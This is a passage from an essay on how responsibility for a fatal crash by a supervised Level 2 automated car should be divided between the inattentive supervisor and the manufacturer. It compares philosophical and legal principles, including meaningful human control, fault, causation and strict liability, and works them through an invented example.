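For cars that people cannot usefully supervise, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would replace the duty to intervene with the tax or compulsory insurance described earlier, perhaps based partly on the distance each user travels.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin considered holding each user responsible for the crashes of their own car, but rejected this because it relies too heavily on luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who speeds and kills a child who runs into the road. Nagel thinks this driver deserves far more blame than an equally careless driver who meets no child, but that a driver who is entirely without fault deserves none, whatever happens. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, since everyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at some risk, often for unnecessary journeys. On Nagel's view,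 luck would then determine how much blame almost every road user deserved, which even Nagel would not accept.

The argument for sharing costs assumes that all users impose similar risks. That is plausible for the cars Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had in mind, which need no supervision, but not for Level 2 cars. If half the supervisors in the invented example watch the road and half look away, their cars hit an average of 55 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. An equal levy would charge the attentive supervisors for almost twice the harm their own cars do. An insurer could charge inattentive supervisors more, but it would then be judging individual conduct again.

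Another objection is that paying for harm does not replace answering for it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the hope that new liability rules alone will solve the problem "legal solutionism". If designers and users all escape blame, they have less reason to be careful. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin partly accept this point and would keep some liability for manufacturers as an incentive to improve their cars. They also would not protect a company that knowingly sold a car with major safety defects because repairs cost too much, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto.

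Otherwise, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit manufacturers' liability enough to keep development going, because safer cars save lives. Patrick Lin had objected that automated cars might save 20,000 people a year but kill 4,000 others who would have lived without them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that the cars should be judged by each person's risk beforehand. Advising a friend to fly because it is safer than going by boat is good advice even if the plane crashes. But they admit that this answer fails if the new cars increase the risk to an identifiable group.

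Pedestrians could be such a group. Suppose, as before, that attentive people driving by hand would hit 50 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. If w is the share of supervisors who watch the road, the automated car would hit 80 − 50w in the same number of encounters. For the car to be as safe for pedestrians as driving by hand, at least 60% of supervisors would have to watch the road. The case for protecting the manufacturer therefore depends on what the company does to keep supervisors attentive.

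### What the manufacturer owed

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have to find out which division of tasks would work best in theory and whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. A manufacturer that expects supervisors to watch should therefore test whether ordinary buyers still do so after months of trouble-free driving. If many look away, the manufacturer can foresee their inattention and has a duty to design for it.

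Driver monitoring is one way to do this. A camera can track where supervisors are looking, and the car can slow down if they ignore its warnings. Suppose this raised the share of supervisors who watch the road from 50% to 90%. With the invented rates, the number of pedestrians hit would fall from 55 to 35 per 10,000 encounters. But the check has to measure attention. The US regulator's investigation of Autopilot found that drivers had crashed even while satisfying the car's checks, and a camera cannot easily detect that a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

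The manufacturer can also limit where the automation runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists might be acceptable on roads that keep it away from them, such as roads with separate lanes for automated vehicles. Missing one pedestrian in a hundred is much less serious on a motorway than in a town centre. A manufacturer that states this limit only in the manual, but lets people switch on the automation anywhere, relies on every buyer to read it.

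A car's name and advertising affect what supervisors expect of it. George and colleagues criticise companies that market their cars as capable of "autonomous driving" while relying on drivers to intervene. A disclaimer does not undo the impression the name creates. The manufacturer owes buyers the same account of the car's limits before a sale as it would give after a crash.

Handovers should leave no doubt about who is driving. George and colleagues recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene, communicating what the automation is about to do, and allocating authority clearly. In a silent failure, the car does not detect the problem, so there is no handover. The manufacturer can still help by choosing an early, gentle braking style.

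### Meaningful human control

Gaps can arise between these duties, since the manufacturer may rely on supervisors to catch failures while supervisors rely on the car not to fail. The principle of meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for people to remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. Including a person in the process does not guarantee such control or responsibility, since their only task might be to press a button when a light comes on.

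Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help but be unable to go out, so the process behind their behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat automation as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

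The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Getting the right result for the wrong reason is not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. For the car in the worked crash, tracking requires at least that:

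- if a pedestrian were in its path, the car would brake
- if the pedestrian were not there, the car would not brake as though they were.

Both statements have to be true in a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for imperfect systems, but somebody has to set a threshold for each use. The definition does not provide one, so deciding whether braking for 99 pedestrians in 100 is enough requires a moral judgement.

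The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the car's engineers know that it misses one pedestrian in a hundred but think it is the supervisor's job to catch these failures. The supervisor accepts that job but believes that the car never misses anyone. Neither has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the car fails the condition.

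Many people's reasons can bear on what a car does. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes how Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons by how closely they relate to the system's behaviour. Near reasons concern how a vehicle carries out a strategy and typically belong to its driver. Distant reasons explain why it adopts the strategy and include society's values and norms.

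A car with manual and automated modes has to respond to different reasons in each. In manual mode, it follows the driver's near reasons by turning when they turn the wheel. In automated mode, it has to act mainly on distant reasons, such as the driver's wish to get home without hurting anyone and the rule that cars stop for pedestrians. In the worked crash, the car followed the supervisor's choice to leave the automation on, but not their wish to avoid killing someone. It would have served that wish better if it had detected the phone and slowed down, so more automation can mean more human control. In the variant where the supervisor grabs the wheel, the near reason for turning conflicts with the distant wish to hurt nobody, and the manufacturer has to decide in advance which should prevail.

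Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. As George and colleagues restate them, they are:

- The designers have defined the conditions in which the system may operate, including the moral ones, and have built in ways of keeping it within them.
- The people and the automation have compatible representations of each other, their surroundings and these conditions.
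- The people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Each of the automation's actions can be linked to at least one person who is aware of their responsibility.

In the example crash, the supervisor had the authority to brake, but the car gave no sign that it had missed the pedestrian. The car therefore lacked the second property at that moment, which also limited the supervisor's control over the outcome.

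### Four kinds of responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control to address four kinds of responsibility gap. The last column below applies their definitions to supervised driving.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions and reasons to others | Engineers cannot tell the victim's family why the car did not brake |
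| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | An authority approves a car using private software that it cannot explain |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers think only about performance and leave safety to the supervisor |

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that machine learning created it. Large organisations already caused harms for which every individual had an excuse. Automated driving involves even more parties, including other drivers who provide data for the software and public agencies that set standards and license drivers. Each may act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse because they could not reasonably have foreseen the result. Victims are then less likely to be compensated, and people may look for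 a scapegoat.

The worked crash does not leave a culpability gap, since the supervisor had no excuse for looking at the phone. There might be one if the supervisor had merely been daydreaming and the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution. Köhler would call that case an accident and deny that it leaves a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and that philosophers should replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction could be useful in the worked crash, where it would separate a problem of evidence (not knowing whether watching would have saved the pedestrian) from a problem of control (making the supervisor answer for failures that they could not catch).

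### Whether the framework is too abstract

Critics often object that the concept of meaningful human control does not show how to build or assess a car. Calvert reports that they have called for a concrete way to apply it, while researchers have interpreted it in increasingly different ways. Calvert responds with principles for applying the concept and a general framework that breaks a system into parts and identifies who can influence each one, from the driver to designers and regulators. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and others proposed a method for scoring how much meaningful control each person can exert.

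This answers the complaint about usability better than it settles disputes about values. Engineers could compare two designs by their scores, but someone would have to decide whose reasons count and how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept their definition can disagree about whether a given system meets it. They also acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

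The tracing condition is also limited as a way to divide responsibility because it requires only one person who can answer for the system. If a safety engineer at the manufacturer meets the condition, we have someone to question, but we still do not know how the manufacturer's neglect compares with the supervisor's.

### Do supervisors feel responsible?

The framework requires people to be aware of their responsibility, and George and colleagues used their simulator to test what affects this awareness. Each of the 24 participants drove once by hand and eight times with automation. In four of the automated drives, the driver and the automation shared the steering continuously. In the other four, control switched to the driver when they turned the wheel. Each drive took under two minutes. The automation failed without warning in every automated drive, and participants then rated statements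 such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" and "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

The researchers made eight predictions about how people would drive with continuous shared steering compared with switching control, and confirmed half of them.

| Prediction for shared steering | Result |
|---|---|
| Faster reactions to the silent failure | Confirmed |
| Less force at the strongest moment of steering | Confirmed |
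| More time to spare before a collision | Confirmed |
| More interventions | Confirmed |
| Less conflict between the driver's and the car's steering | No difference found |
| Fewer reversals of the steering wheel | No difference found |
| Smoother driving | No difference found |
| Larger departures from the automation's planned path | No difference found |

Reactions and interventions differed greatly, but some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured them. With shared steering, they counted an intervention whenever the driver's force began to oppose the car's, whereas with switching control they counted one when the driver took over completely.

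They also made 15 predictions about how driving behaviour would relate to the ratings, and confirmed only one. People felt that the car understood them better when their steering conflicted less with the car's. This result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for testing 15 predictions at once. The car followed a fixed path and never adapted to the driver, so it did not actually understand anyone. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who reacted more slowly felt more in control. That result would not remain significant after the correction, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a feeling of control as evidence of control.

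George and colleagues expected people to feel more responsible when they intervened more often or moved the car further from its planned path, but found no evidence for either relationship. Participants rated their responsibility fairly high with both designs, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment had 24 participants, most of them students or researchers in Delft, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

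George and colleagues suggest that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system limited their ability to act on it. The experiment cannot confirm this, because everyone received the same instruction to intervene. If they are right, manufacturers can make supervisors feel responsible simply by telling them they are, whether or not the supervisors can prevent a crash. A supervisor who accepts blame after a crash may then be repeating what the manufacturer told them in the terms of use.

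In written comments, some participants said they felt less responsible on straight, quiet roads and more responsible in dangerous situations or when they distrusted the car. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, goes further and proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Suryana puts this thesis forward for debate, and short simulator drives and interviews could not show that this is the only way to keep operators feeling responsible. If the thesis is right, manufacturers would face an awkward choice, because they sell automation partly by promising relaxed driving. Suryana also concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether the tracing condition is met. For example, a car's data recorder might show that a supervisor never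 touched the wheel, but not what they believed their job to be.

### Duties in the worked crash and its variant

The supervisor in the example crash neglected the duty to watch. Whether the manufacturer neglected anything depends on facts not yet specified. If it had tested the car with ordinary drivers, told buyers about the failure rate and installed effective monitoring, its only remaining fault, if any, would be allowing a car with that failure rate on streets with pedestrians. If instead it knew that half its customers looked away, called the system "self-driving" and monitored nobody, it would have neglected several duties and, at the example's invented rates, sold a car that hit 55 pedestrians where attentive drivers would have hit 50.

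The manufacturer's neglect would not cancel the supervisor's, because each owed the pedestrian something different and each could have failed completely. A misleading name might make the supervisor less blameworthy for trusting the car, but it would be a poor excuse if the supervisor had read and understood the warnings.

In the variant, the supervisor has a different duty, which is not to override the car without good reason. This conflicts with the manufacturer's duty to make intervening easy, and we can weigh the two using the invented rates. If all supervisors watch the road, they catch 70 silent failures in 10,000 encounters. If the manufacturer had to allow every override or none, allowing them would save lives as long as supervisors wrongly hit fewer than 70 pedestrians in those encounters. It could also allow only some overrides, for example by letting supervisors brake at any time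 but making the car resist a sharp turn towards a pedestrian it has detected.

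## Choosing a principle for dividing responsibility

People can agree about everything the supervisor and the manufacturer in the worked crash did and failed to do, and still disagree about how much responsibility each bears, because they have different views of what a share should depend on. Carmakers, lawyers and philosophers have defended at least seven principles:

- The last party able to prevent the harm bears it.
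- The party doing the driving bears most of it.
- Shares follow causal contribution.
- Shares follow the ability to control the outcome.
- Shares follow degree of fault.
- Shares follow the role assigned to each party.
- Whoever creates the risk and profits from it bears it.

The automation cannot answer for a share of its own, so whatever a principle assigns to it goes to the manufacturer here.

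### The last party able to act

The argument for holding the last party responsible is that every earlier mistake was harmless until that party failed. Courts once applied a version of this principle called last clear chance. It softened the old rule of contributory negligence, under which injured people recovered nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the injury at all. In an 1842 English case, a man had left his donkey at the roadside with its legs tied, and a wagon travelling too fast hit and killed it. The owner had been careless but could still recover his loss, because the driver could have avoided the donkey by driving with reasonable care.

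American lawyers later set limits on the doctrine. If the injured person could no longer escape, the other party was liable for missing a danger that proper attention would have revealed. If the injured person could have escaped but was not paying attention, the other party was liable only if they knew the person was there and had reason to realise the person was inattentive.

Courts used the last clear chance doctrine to settle disputes between an injured person and a defendant. Using it to decide whether a manufacturer or a supervisor is responsible extends it beyond that purpose. The manufacturer is then like the donkey's owner, who left a danger on the road, and the supervisor is like the wagon driver, who could still have avoided it.

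The Supreme Court of California abolished the doctrine of last clear chance in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). A driver had turned left across the path of a taxi that was going too fast through a junction on a yellow light. Both drivers were careless, so the trial court awarded the injured driver nothing. The Supreme Court replaced this rule of contributory negligence with liability in proportion to fault. Last clear chance had made the all-or-nothing rule less harsh, and the judges reasoned that once damages were proportional to fault, keeping the doctrine would only give careless claimants a windfall.

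As a moral principle, it also has the problem that who had the last chance is a matter of timing. The manufacturer had months to find and fix the failure, whereas the supervisor had 3.75 seconds. A later mistake also doesn't always remove responsibility for an earlier one. In an Australian case decided in 1961, a careless driver caused an accident, a doctor stopped to help, and a second careless driver killed the doctor. The second driver clearly had the last chance to avoid the death, but the first still had to contribute a quarter of the damages.

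A defender of the principle could reply that it applies only to a *clear* chance, and that someone who sees a danger and can easily remove it has no excuse for leaving it to others. This reply is convincing when a supervisor watches the car head for a pedestrian and does nothing, but less convincing when the supervisor doesn't know the pedestrian is there.

It is also unclear who had the last chance to prevent the death in the worked crash. Whoever braked had to start 25 m from the pedestrian. A person needs about a second to react and a computer needs less, so for a moment the automation could still have prevented the death when the supervisor no longer could. We can count the supervisor as the last party only if we treat the automation's failure as finished and the supervisor as its backup, which already assumes something about their roles.

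### The party driving and the party assigned to watch

Whoever steers and brakes makes nearly all the decisions that determine where a car goes. When an ordinary car hits someone, we hold the driver responsible, not a passenger who could have shouted a warning. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer bears most of the responsibility for the crash in the worked example, because its automation was driving.

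Driving lessons are a counterexample to dividing responsibility by how much of the driving each party does. The learner does all the driving, but if the learner hits a cyclist while an instructor with a second brake pedal is reading messages, most people would blame the instructor more. The best reply is that everyone knows learners are on the road because they cannot yet drive well, and a company that sells an automated driver for use on public roads cannot make that excuse. But this reply makes responsibility depend on how competent the driver is supposed to be, and the amount of driving matters only as a rough sign of that competence.

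Carmakers usually prefer to divide responsibility by role. According to Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024), their position is that a Level 2 car needs constant human oversight, so the person in the driver's seat is fully responsible when the automation fails. Assigning the whole task to one person has a practical advantage, because if the supervisor and the manufacturer each thought the other was checking for pedestrians, perhaps neither would check.

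Robertson argues that the carmakers are probably wrong about both the law and the ethics. American product liability law already lets courts divide liability between a driver and a manufacturer. Driving such a car is also a collaboration between the two. Carmakers use marketing to win the driver's trust, and the driver cannot always react in time when that trust proves misplaced. A carmaker may also undermine the role it assigns to drivers. A 2016 Tesla video opened with the statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

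The role principle is easier to defend if it also requires that the company assign the role honestly and that ordinary people be able to perform it. The supervisor in the example crash would still bear some of the responsibility, because anyone can put down a phone, but not all of it, because even attentive supervisors miss 30 in 100 silent failures.

### Causal contribution and ability

A more neutral approach is to divide responsibility by how much each party contributed to the death. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* derives this principle from the common belief that people are responsible only for what they cause. If that is true of whole outcomes, it seems that people who cause part of an outcome should be responsible only for that part.

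The principle makes responsibility depend on luck. Suppose the car's brakes had also been worn out, so that braking could not have stopped it. The supervisor would have behaved the same way, but their contribution to the death would arguably have been smaller. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck" and thinks it is everywhere. For example, almost everyone in rich countries emits enough carbon to do some environmental damage, and luck determines whose emissions do more. Anyone who holds a careless driver who kills a pedestrian responsible for more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody already accepts that luck affects responsibility.

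The principle takes no account of how people behaved, which is harder to defend. The death required both the automation's failure and the supervisor's, so a causal measure such as the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each, whether the manufacturer tested the car for years or not at all. We could count only wrongful contributions, but then we would be judging fault as well as causation.

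Dividing responsibility by ability avoids holding people responsible for what they could not have prevented. Philosophers illustrate this with a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother with a rescue, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is responsible for not trying but, on this view, not for the child's death. People's everyday judgements also partly follow ability. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

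Dividing responsibility by ability alone faces two objections. First, the most able person may have no special duty to act. A champion swimmer on the beach could save a drowning child more easily than the father who is supposed to be watching, but the father's inattention is the greater failure. Second, people could reduce their share by making themselves less able, for example by looking at a phone or never testing a product. Measuring what each party could have done if they had met their duties resolves both objections.

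The chance that watching would have saved this pedestrian is 62.5%. Suppose that a better design, which the manufacturer owed its customers, would have prevented half of such crashes. If shares are proportional to these chances, the supervisor's share is

0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.5) = 0.56, or 56%

and the manufacturer's is 44%. If the better design would have prevented nine in ten, the supervisor's share falls to 0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.9), or 41%. The result therefore depends on an engineering question about what the manufacturer could have built at the time.

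### Degree of fault

The Supreme Court of California chose to divide responsibility by fault because it considered a system unfair if it based liability on fault but ignored how much fault each party had. Under this principle, we compare how far each party fell short of its duty. This explains why we distinguish a manufacturer that tested carefully from one that did not, even when their cars cause the same harm.

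British courts combine fault with causation. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a case about a schoolgirl who had stepped in front of a car, the UK Supreme Court considered both the blameworthiness of each party's conduct and its "causative potency", or power to bring about the harm. A car can do far more damage than a pedestrian, so drivers carry a heavy burden. Scotland's Court of Session (2022) described a judge weighing the same two factors to divide responsibility between two defendants, a surgeon and a health board.

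But fault is difficult to measure. In *Jackson v Murray*, a Scottish appeal court assigned the girl 70% of the responsibility, and the UK Supreme Court reduced her share to 50% by three votes to two. *Contributory negligence apportionment*, an article from the barristers' chambers Farrar's Building, describes another case, in which a drunk driver hit a woman walking in the middle of the road. The trial judge considered her 60% to blame, and the appeal court 40%. Lord Reed, who gave the leading judgment in *Jackson*, accepted that nobody can show an apportionment to be correct.

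The Supreme Court of California had already considered this problem and thought that guidelines and specific questions could help juries. These may make the division more consistent, but they cannot establish how many percentage points of fault to assign for using a phone. A division that is wrong by 20 points may still be better than an exact rule that makes one party pay for everything. The court also rejected a compromise in which claimants recover in proportion to fault only if they were less at fault than the defendant. A claimant with 49% of the fault would recover 51% of the damages, while one with 50% would recover nothing, so a small error in the estimate could determine whether the claimant recovers anything.

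A more serious problem arises when nobody is at fault. Robertson quotes an example in which 90% of drivers supervise their cars well and are 50% safer for it, while the other 10% supervise badly and become twice as dangerous. If all these drivers started with the same risk, the overall risk would be

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

of what it was before. Selling a product that reduces crashes by 35% may not be wrong, although it will sometimes kill people. If it kills someone while an attentive supervisor is doing their best, dividing responsibility by fault produces no shares at all. It may be proper that nobody is to blame for such an accident, as Köhler holds, but the victim's family still has lost income and funeral costs, and if nobody else pays for these, the family does.

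### Creating the risk and profiting from it

The final principle avoids that result by making those who create a risk pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they were careless. It is one of the ideas behind strict product liability. In *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reiterated that strict liability was meant to make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, because they put the products on the market and the people injured are "powerless to protect themselves". A manufacturer can also spread the cost among its customers through prices.

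That reasoning strongly favours the pedestrian, who gained nothing from the car's automation and could not inspect it. It helps much less in dividing the cost between the manufacturer and the supervisor, because the supervisor also created the risk, by engaging the automation and looking away, and also benefited, by being free to read messages. The manufacturer gained money and the supervisor gained convenience, so we cannot simply compare the amounts. We could say the manufacturer created the risk on a much larger scale, but this death involved only one of its cars.

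In *Daly*, a man died after he crashed his Opel into a metal fence, a door opened and he was thrown out. His family sued over the door latch, and the defendants pointed out that he had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock. Opponents of dividing the loss said that comparing a product's defect with a person's carelessness was like comparing apples and oranges. The judges agreed that the concepts differed but thought courts could still divide the loss fairly. They suggested "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" as a more accurate name than comparative fault. They emphasised that strict liability requires a defect and does not make a manufacturer the insurer of everyone who uses its product. A manufacturer that created a risk can therefore share the loss with a user who was careless.

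### Whether responsibility is a fixed quantity

All these ways of dividing responsibility seem to assume that the total is fixed, so that giving more to the supervisor leaves less for the manufacturer. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this assumption in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), arguing that a person's responsibility for an outcome does not decrease simply because other people are also responsible for it. The word "sharing" is misleading because it suggests that each person has less responsibility when more people are responsible.

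Dividing blame like a pie has absurd consequences. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* uses a Shirley Jackson story in which about 300 villagers stone a person to death. If they share the blame equally, each has only 1/300 of the blame for a murder. Anyone could then avoid being guilty of murder by recruiting more people to help. The philosopher Steven Sverdlik discusses four people who together push a car and destroy it, and three who let an accident victim die by refusing to help. In both cases, many people hold each member of the group responsible for the entire outcome. Similarly, a manufacturer should not be able to reduce each engineer's blame by assigning 300 engineers to the braking software instead of 30.

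Other philosophers agree that there is no fixed pie, but think that a person's responsibility can still be partial. They compare three versions of a shooting:

| Case | What happens | Zimmerman | Alex Kaiserman | Chockler and Halpern's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | One bullet kills the victim | Fully responsible | Fully responsible | 1 |
| Two assassins | Two bullets hit at once, and either would have killed | Each fully responsible | Each fully responsible | 1/2 each |
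| Two assassins, hardy victim | Two bullets hit at once, and the victim dies only because there are two | Each fully responsible | Each partly responsible | 1 each |

Kaiserman's reason for the last result is that each bullet only partly caused the death. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf, the assassin who fired the first would be partially responsible to the same degree, although no one else would be responsible at all. Each assassin's responsibility depends on how much their own bullet contributed, so the assassins are not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between them. Kaiserman also thinks that Chockler and Halpern make the mistake Zimmerman warned about, since their formula lowers a voter's score simply because more people voted the same way.

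Zimmerman replies to Kaiserman that every shot depends on other conditions, such as the absence of a wall or a bulletproof vest, and that the second bullet is just one more condition. Kaiserman answers that when we assign responsibility, we treat what is normal, such as the absence of a wall, as background and only what is abnormal as a cause. A second assassin is abnormal and so counts as a cause.

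Bernstein discusses the same shootings and thinks the disagreement comes from two ideas of causation. If causing a death means producing it, a bullet that would have killed by itself contributes more than one that could kill only with others. If it means making a difference to whether the victim dies, the bullet that could kill only with others contributes more, because the victim would have survived without it. Bernstein finds no clear rule for choosing between these ideas. Many people also feel that if 100 assassins each pressed a button that was enough to kill, each would be less responsible because there were so many, which is hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's view.

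The worked crash resembles the case of the hardy victim, since neither the automation's failure nor the supervisor's would have killed the pedestrian alone. On Zimmerman's view, the manufacturer and the supervisor are each as responsible as if the other had not been involved. On Kaiserman's, each is only partly responsible, provided that both failures were abnormal. A manufacturer could object that failing in one encounter out of a hundred is normal for a Level 2 car, which is why the car has a supervisor. The car's failure would then be a background condition, and the supervisor's inattention would be the whole cause. A pedestrian would reply that cars normally stop for people. Whether the car's failure counts as a cause therefore depends on what everyone is entitled to expect of the car.

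Compensation differs from blame because the loss is a limited amount. Suppose the pedestrian's death costs the family 1 million euros, another invented figure. If the manufacturer and the supervisor were each fully responsible and each paid in full, the family would receive twice what it had lost. The payments have to add up to 1 million euros, so if one party pays more, another can pay less. But blaming the manufacturer does not reduce the supervisor's blame, so both can owe the family a full apology.

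Anyone who thinks that responsibility has no fixed total therefore needs a separate rule for turning it into payments. One option is to set each party's share of the loss by dividing their responsibility by the total. If both are fully responsible, each pays 500,000 euros. But each would also pay 500,000 if both were only slightly responsible and most of the cause was something else, such as a sudden fog. Kaiserman thinks that a wrongdoer should pay only in proportion to how much the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If the supervisor and the manufacturer contributed 20% each and the fog 60%, they would pay 200,000 each and the family would bear the remaining 600,000. Whether this is fair depends on whether it is worse to make wrongdoers pay for bad luck or to make victims bear that part of the loss.

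### The principles applied to the worked crash

The table assigns shares for the purpose of paying compensation. It assumes that the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

| Principle | Who bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last party able to act | The supervisor, if the automation's failure counts as finished | Only the supervisor could still have braked |
| The party driving | Mostly the manufacturer | Its automation was steering and controlling the speed |
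| Causal contribution | Half each | Both failures were necessary for the death |
| Ability to control | 56% supervisor, 44% manufacturer, or 41% and 59% | Watching had a 62.5% chance of preventing the death, and a better design a 50% or 90% chance |
| Degree of fault | Mostly the supervisor if the manufacturer took due care; otherwise both | The supervisor was looking at a phone, and the manufacturer's fault depends on its testing, warnings and monitoring |
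| Assigned role | The supervisor | Watching for failures is the supervisor's job at Level 2 |
| Creating and profiting from the risk | Mostly the manufacturer | It designed the car, sold it and earned money from it |

In the variant, where the automation was steering safely past the pedestrian until the supervisor turned the wheel, most of the principles assign responsibility to the supervisor. The supervisor acted last, was driving from the moment they overrode the automation, and could have prevented the death by doing nothing. Their action was also the only cause, unless we count the car's yielding to the wheel as another. The principle that the driver bears most gives the right answer only if "the driver" means whoever was in control when the error happened. If it means whoever drove for most of the journey, the manufacturer would bear most of the responsibility for a mistake that its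 automation did not make.

Fault is less certain in the variant. A supervisor who grabbed the wheel as a prank would be entirely at fault, whereas one who thought the car had not detected the pedestrian might have made only a small error, or none if the car gave no sign that it had detected anyone. The role principle also gives an awkward answer, because the supervisor's role is to intervene when something seems wrong. If they bear the whole loss both for failing to intervene and for intervening by mistake, they carry all the risk of an uncertain situation.

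If creating the risk were enough by itself, the manufacturer might still have to pay in the variant, because it sold a car that lets people override good steering with bad. But under the Californian version of strict liability, it would have to pay only if the design was defective. According to a Californian ruling that Robertson quotes, once the family showed that the design had caused the death, the manufacturer would have to prove that the design was not defective. The manufacturer could argue that supervisors also need to correct the automation when it is wrong, but that argument would be weak if the manufacturer could have made the car block dangerous overrides while allowing the others.

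### What the disagreements depend on

Some of the conflicts between the principles disappear once we know more facts. If the manufacturer knew that half its customers looked away from the road, and it did nothing about this, both fault and risk creation require it to pay a substantial share. The two principles conflict only if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. We then have to decide whether a manufacturer that did nothing wrong should pay for harm caused by a vehicle it expected to profit from.

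How much the principles of ability and role conflict depends on how well supervisors can catch failures. If attentive supervisors caught 99% of silent failures, dividing responsibility by role would demand little more than they could do. If they caught 70%, it would make them bear some losses they could not have avoided, and at 50%, many. The catch rate therefore determines how unfair the carmakers' position is, but not whether that unfairness is acceptable.

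The conflict between holding the last party responsible and holding the driver responsible is mainly about values. Someone who thinks a backup relieves the party it backs up will hold the manufacturer less responsible, while someone who thinks a backup is extra protection for the pedestrian will say the manufacturer owes the same care as if there were no supervisor. The second position seems better, because pedestrians did not agree to exchange a reliable car for a less reliable one with a supervisor.

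Changing one fact helps show which principles still give sensible results. Suppose the supervisor had no phone, watched the road throughout and still failed to brake in time, as 30 in every 100 attentive supervisors do. Dividing responsibility by degree of fault gives this supervisor no share. Dividing it by ability does the same, if ability is measured by what the supervisor could have done by meeting their duties. Causal contribution still gives them half. The last-party principle still gives them all the responsibility unless their chance to act was not clear enough, and the role principle does too unless the role required only attention. A principle that gives this supervisor the same share as one who was reading messages leaves out an important difference between them.

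### Combining principles

No single principle works well for every part of the problem, so it is reasonable to combine them. Each combination sacrifices something, though.

One option is to divide the loss by fault but cap the supervisor's share at the chance that watching would have prevented the death. Suppose a judge assigns 80% of the fault to the supervisor and 20% to the manufacturer. With a cap of 62.5%, the supervisor pays 625,000 of the 1 million euros instead of 800,000. If attentive supervisors caught only half of silent failures, the cap would fall to 37.5%, and the supervisor would pay 375,000 euros. A manufacturer that gives supervisors little chance to intervene therefore couldn't pass most of the cost on to them.

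A cap based on probability makes sense over many crashes, even though in any single crash watching would either have saved the pedestrian or not. Supervisors who look away in 10,000 encounters are involved in 80 deaths, and watching would have prevented 50 of them. If these supervisors paid 62.5% of the cost of all 80 deaths, their payments would equal the full cost of 50 deaths.

Under the cap, payments no longer follow fault. In the example, the supervisor no longer has to pay 175,000 euros. If the manufacturer pays that amount, its share rises from 20% to 37.5%, which is more than its share of the fault. Otherwise, the family bears the loss. The cap also depends on catch rates that researchers cannot yet measure precisely, and it applies only to the death. The supervisor is just as much to blame for looking at the phone, whatever the chance that putting it down would have helped.

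Another option is to use different principles for compensation and blame. The manufacturer would first pay for the family's whole loss, because it created the risk and the family should not have to wait while others argue about who was careless. It could then recover the supervisor's share, according to fault and perhaps with the cap. Blame would depend on fault from the start, and the shares of blame would not have to add up to a fixed total. This option protects the pedestrian's family best. But a manufacturer that took every precaution would still have to pay first, and would lose the supervisor's share if the supervisor had no money or insurance. Manufacturers would have to raise the price of every car to cover such losses, so careful supervisors would pay for other supervisors' carelessness.

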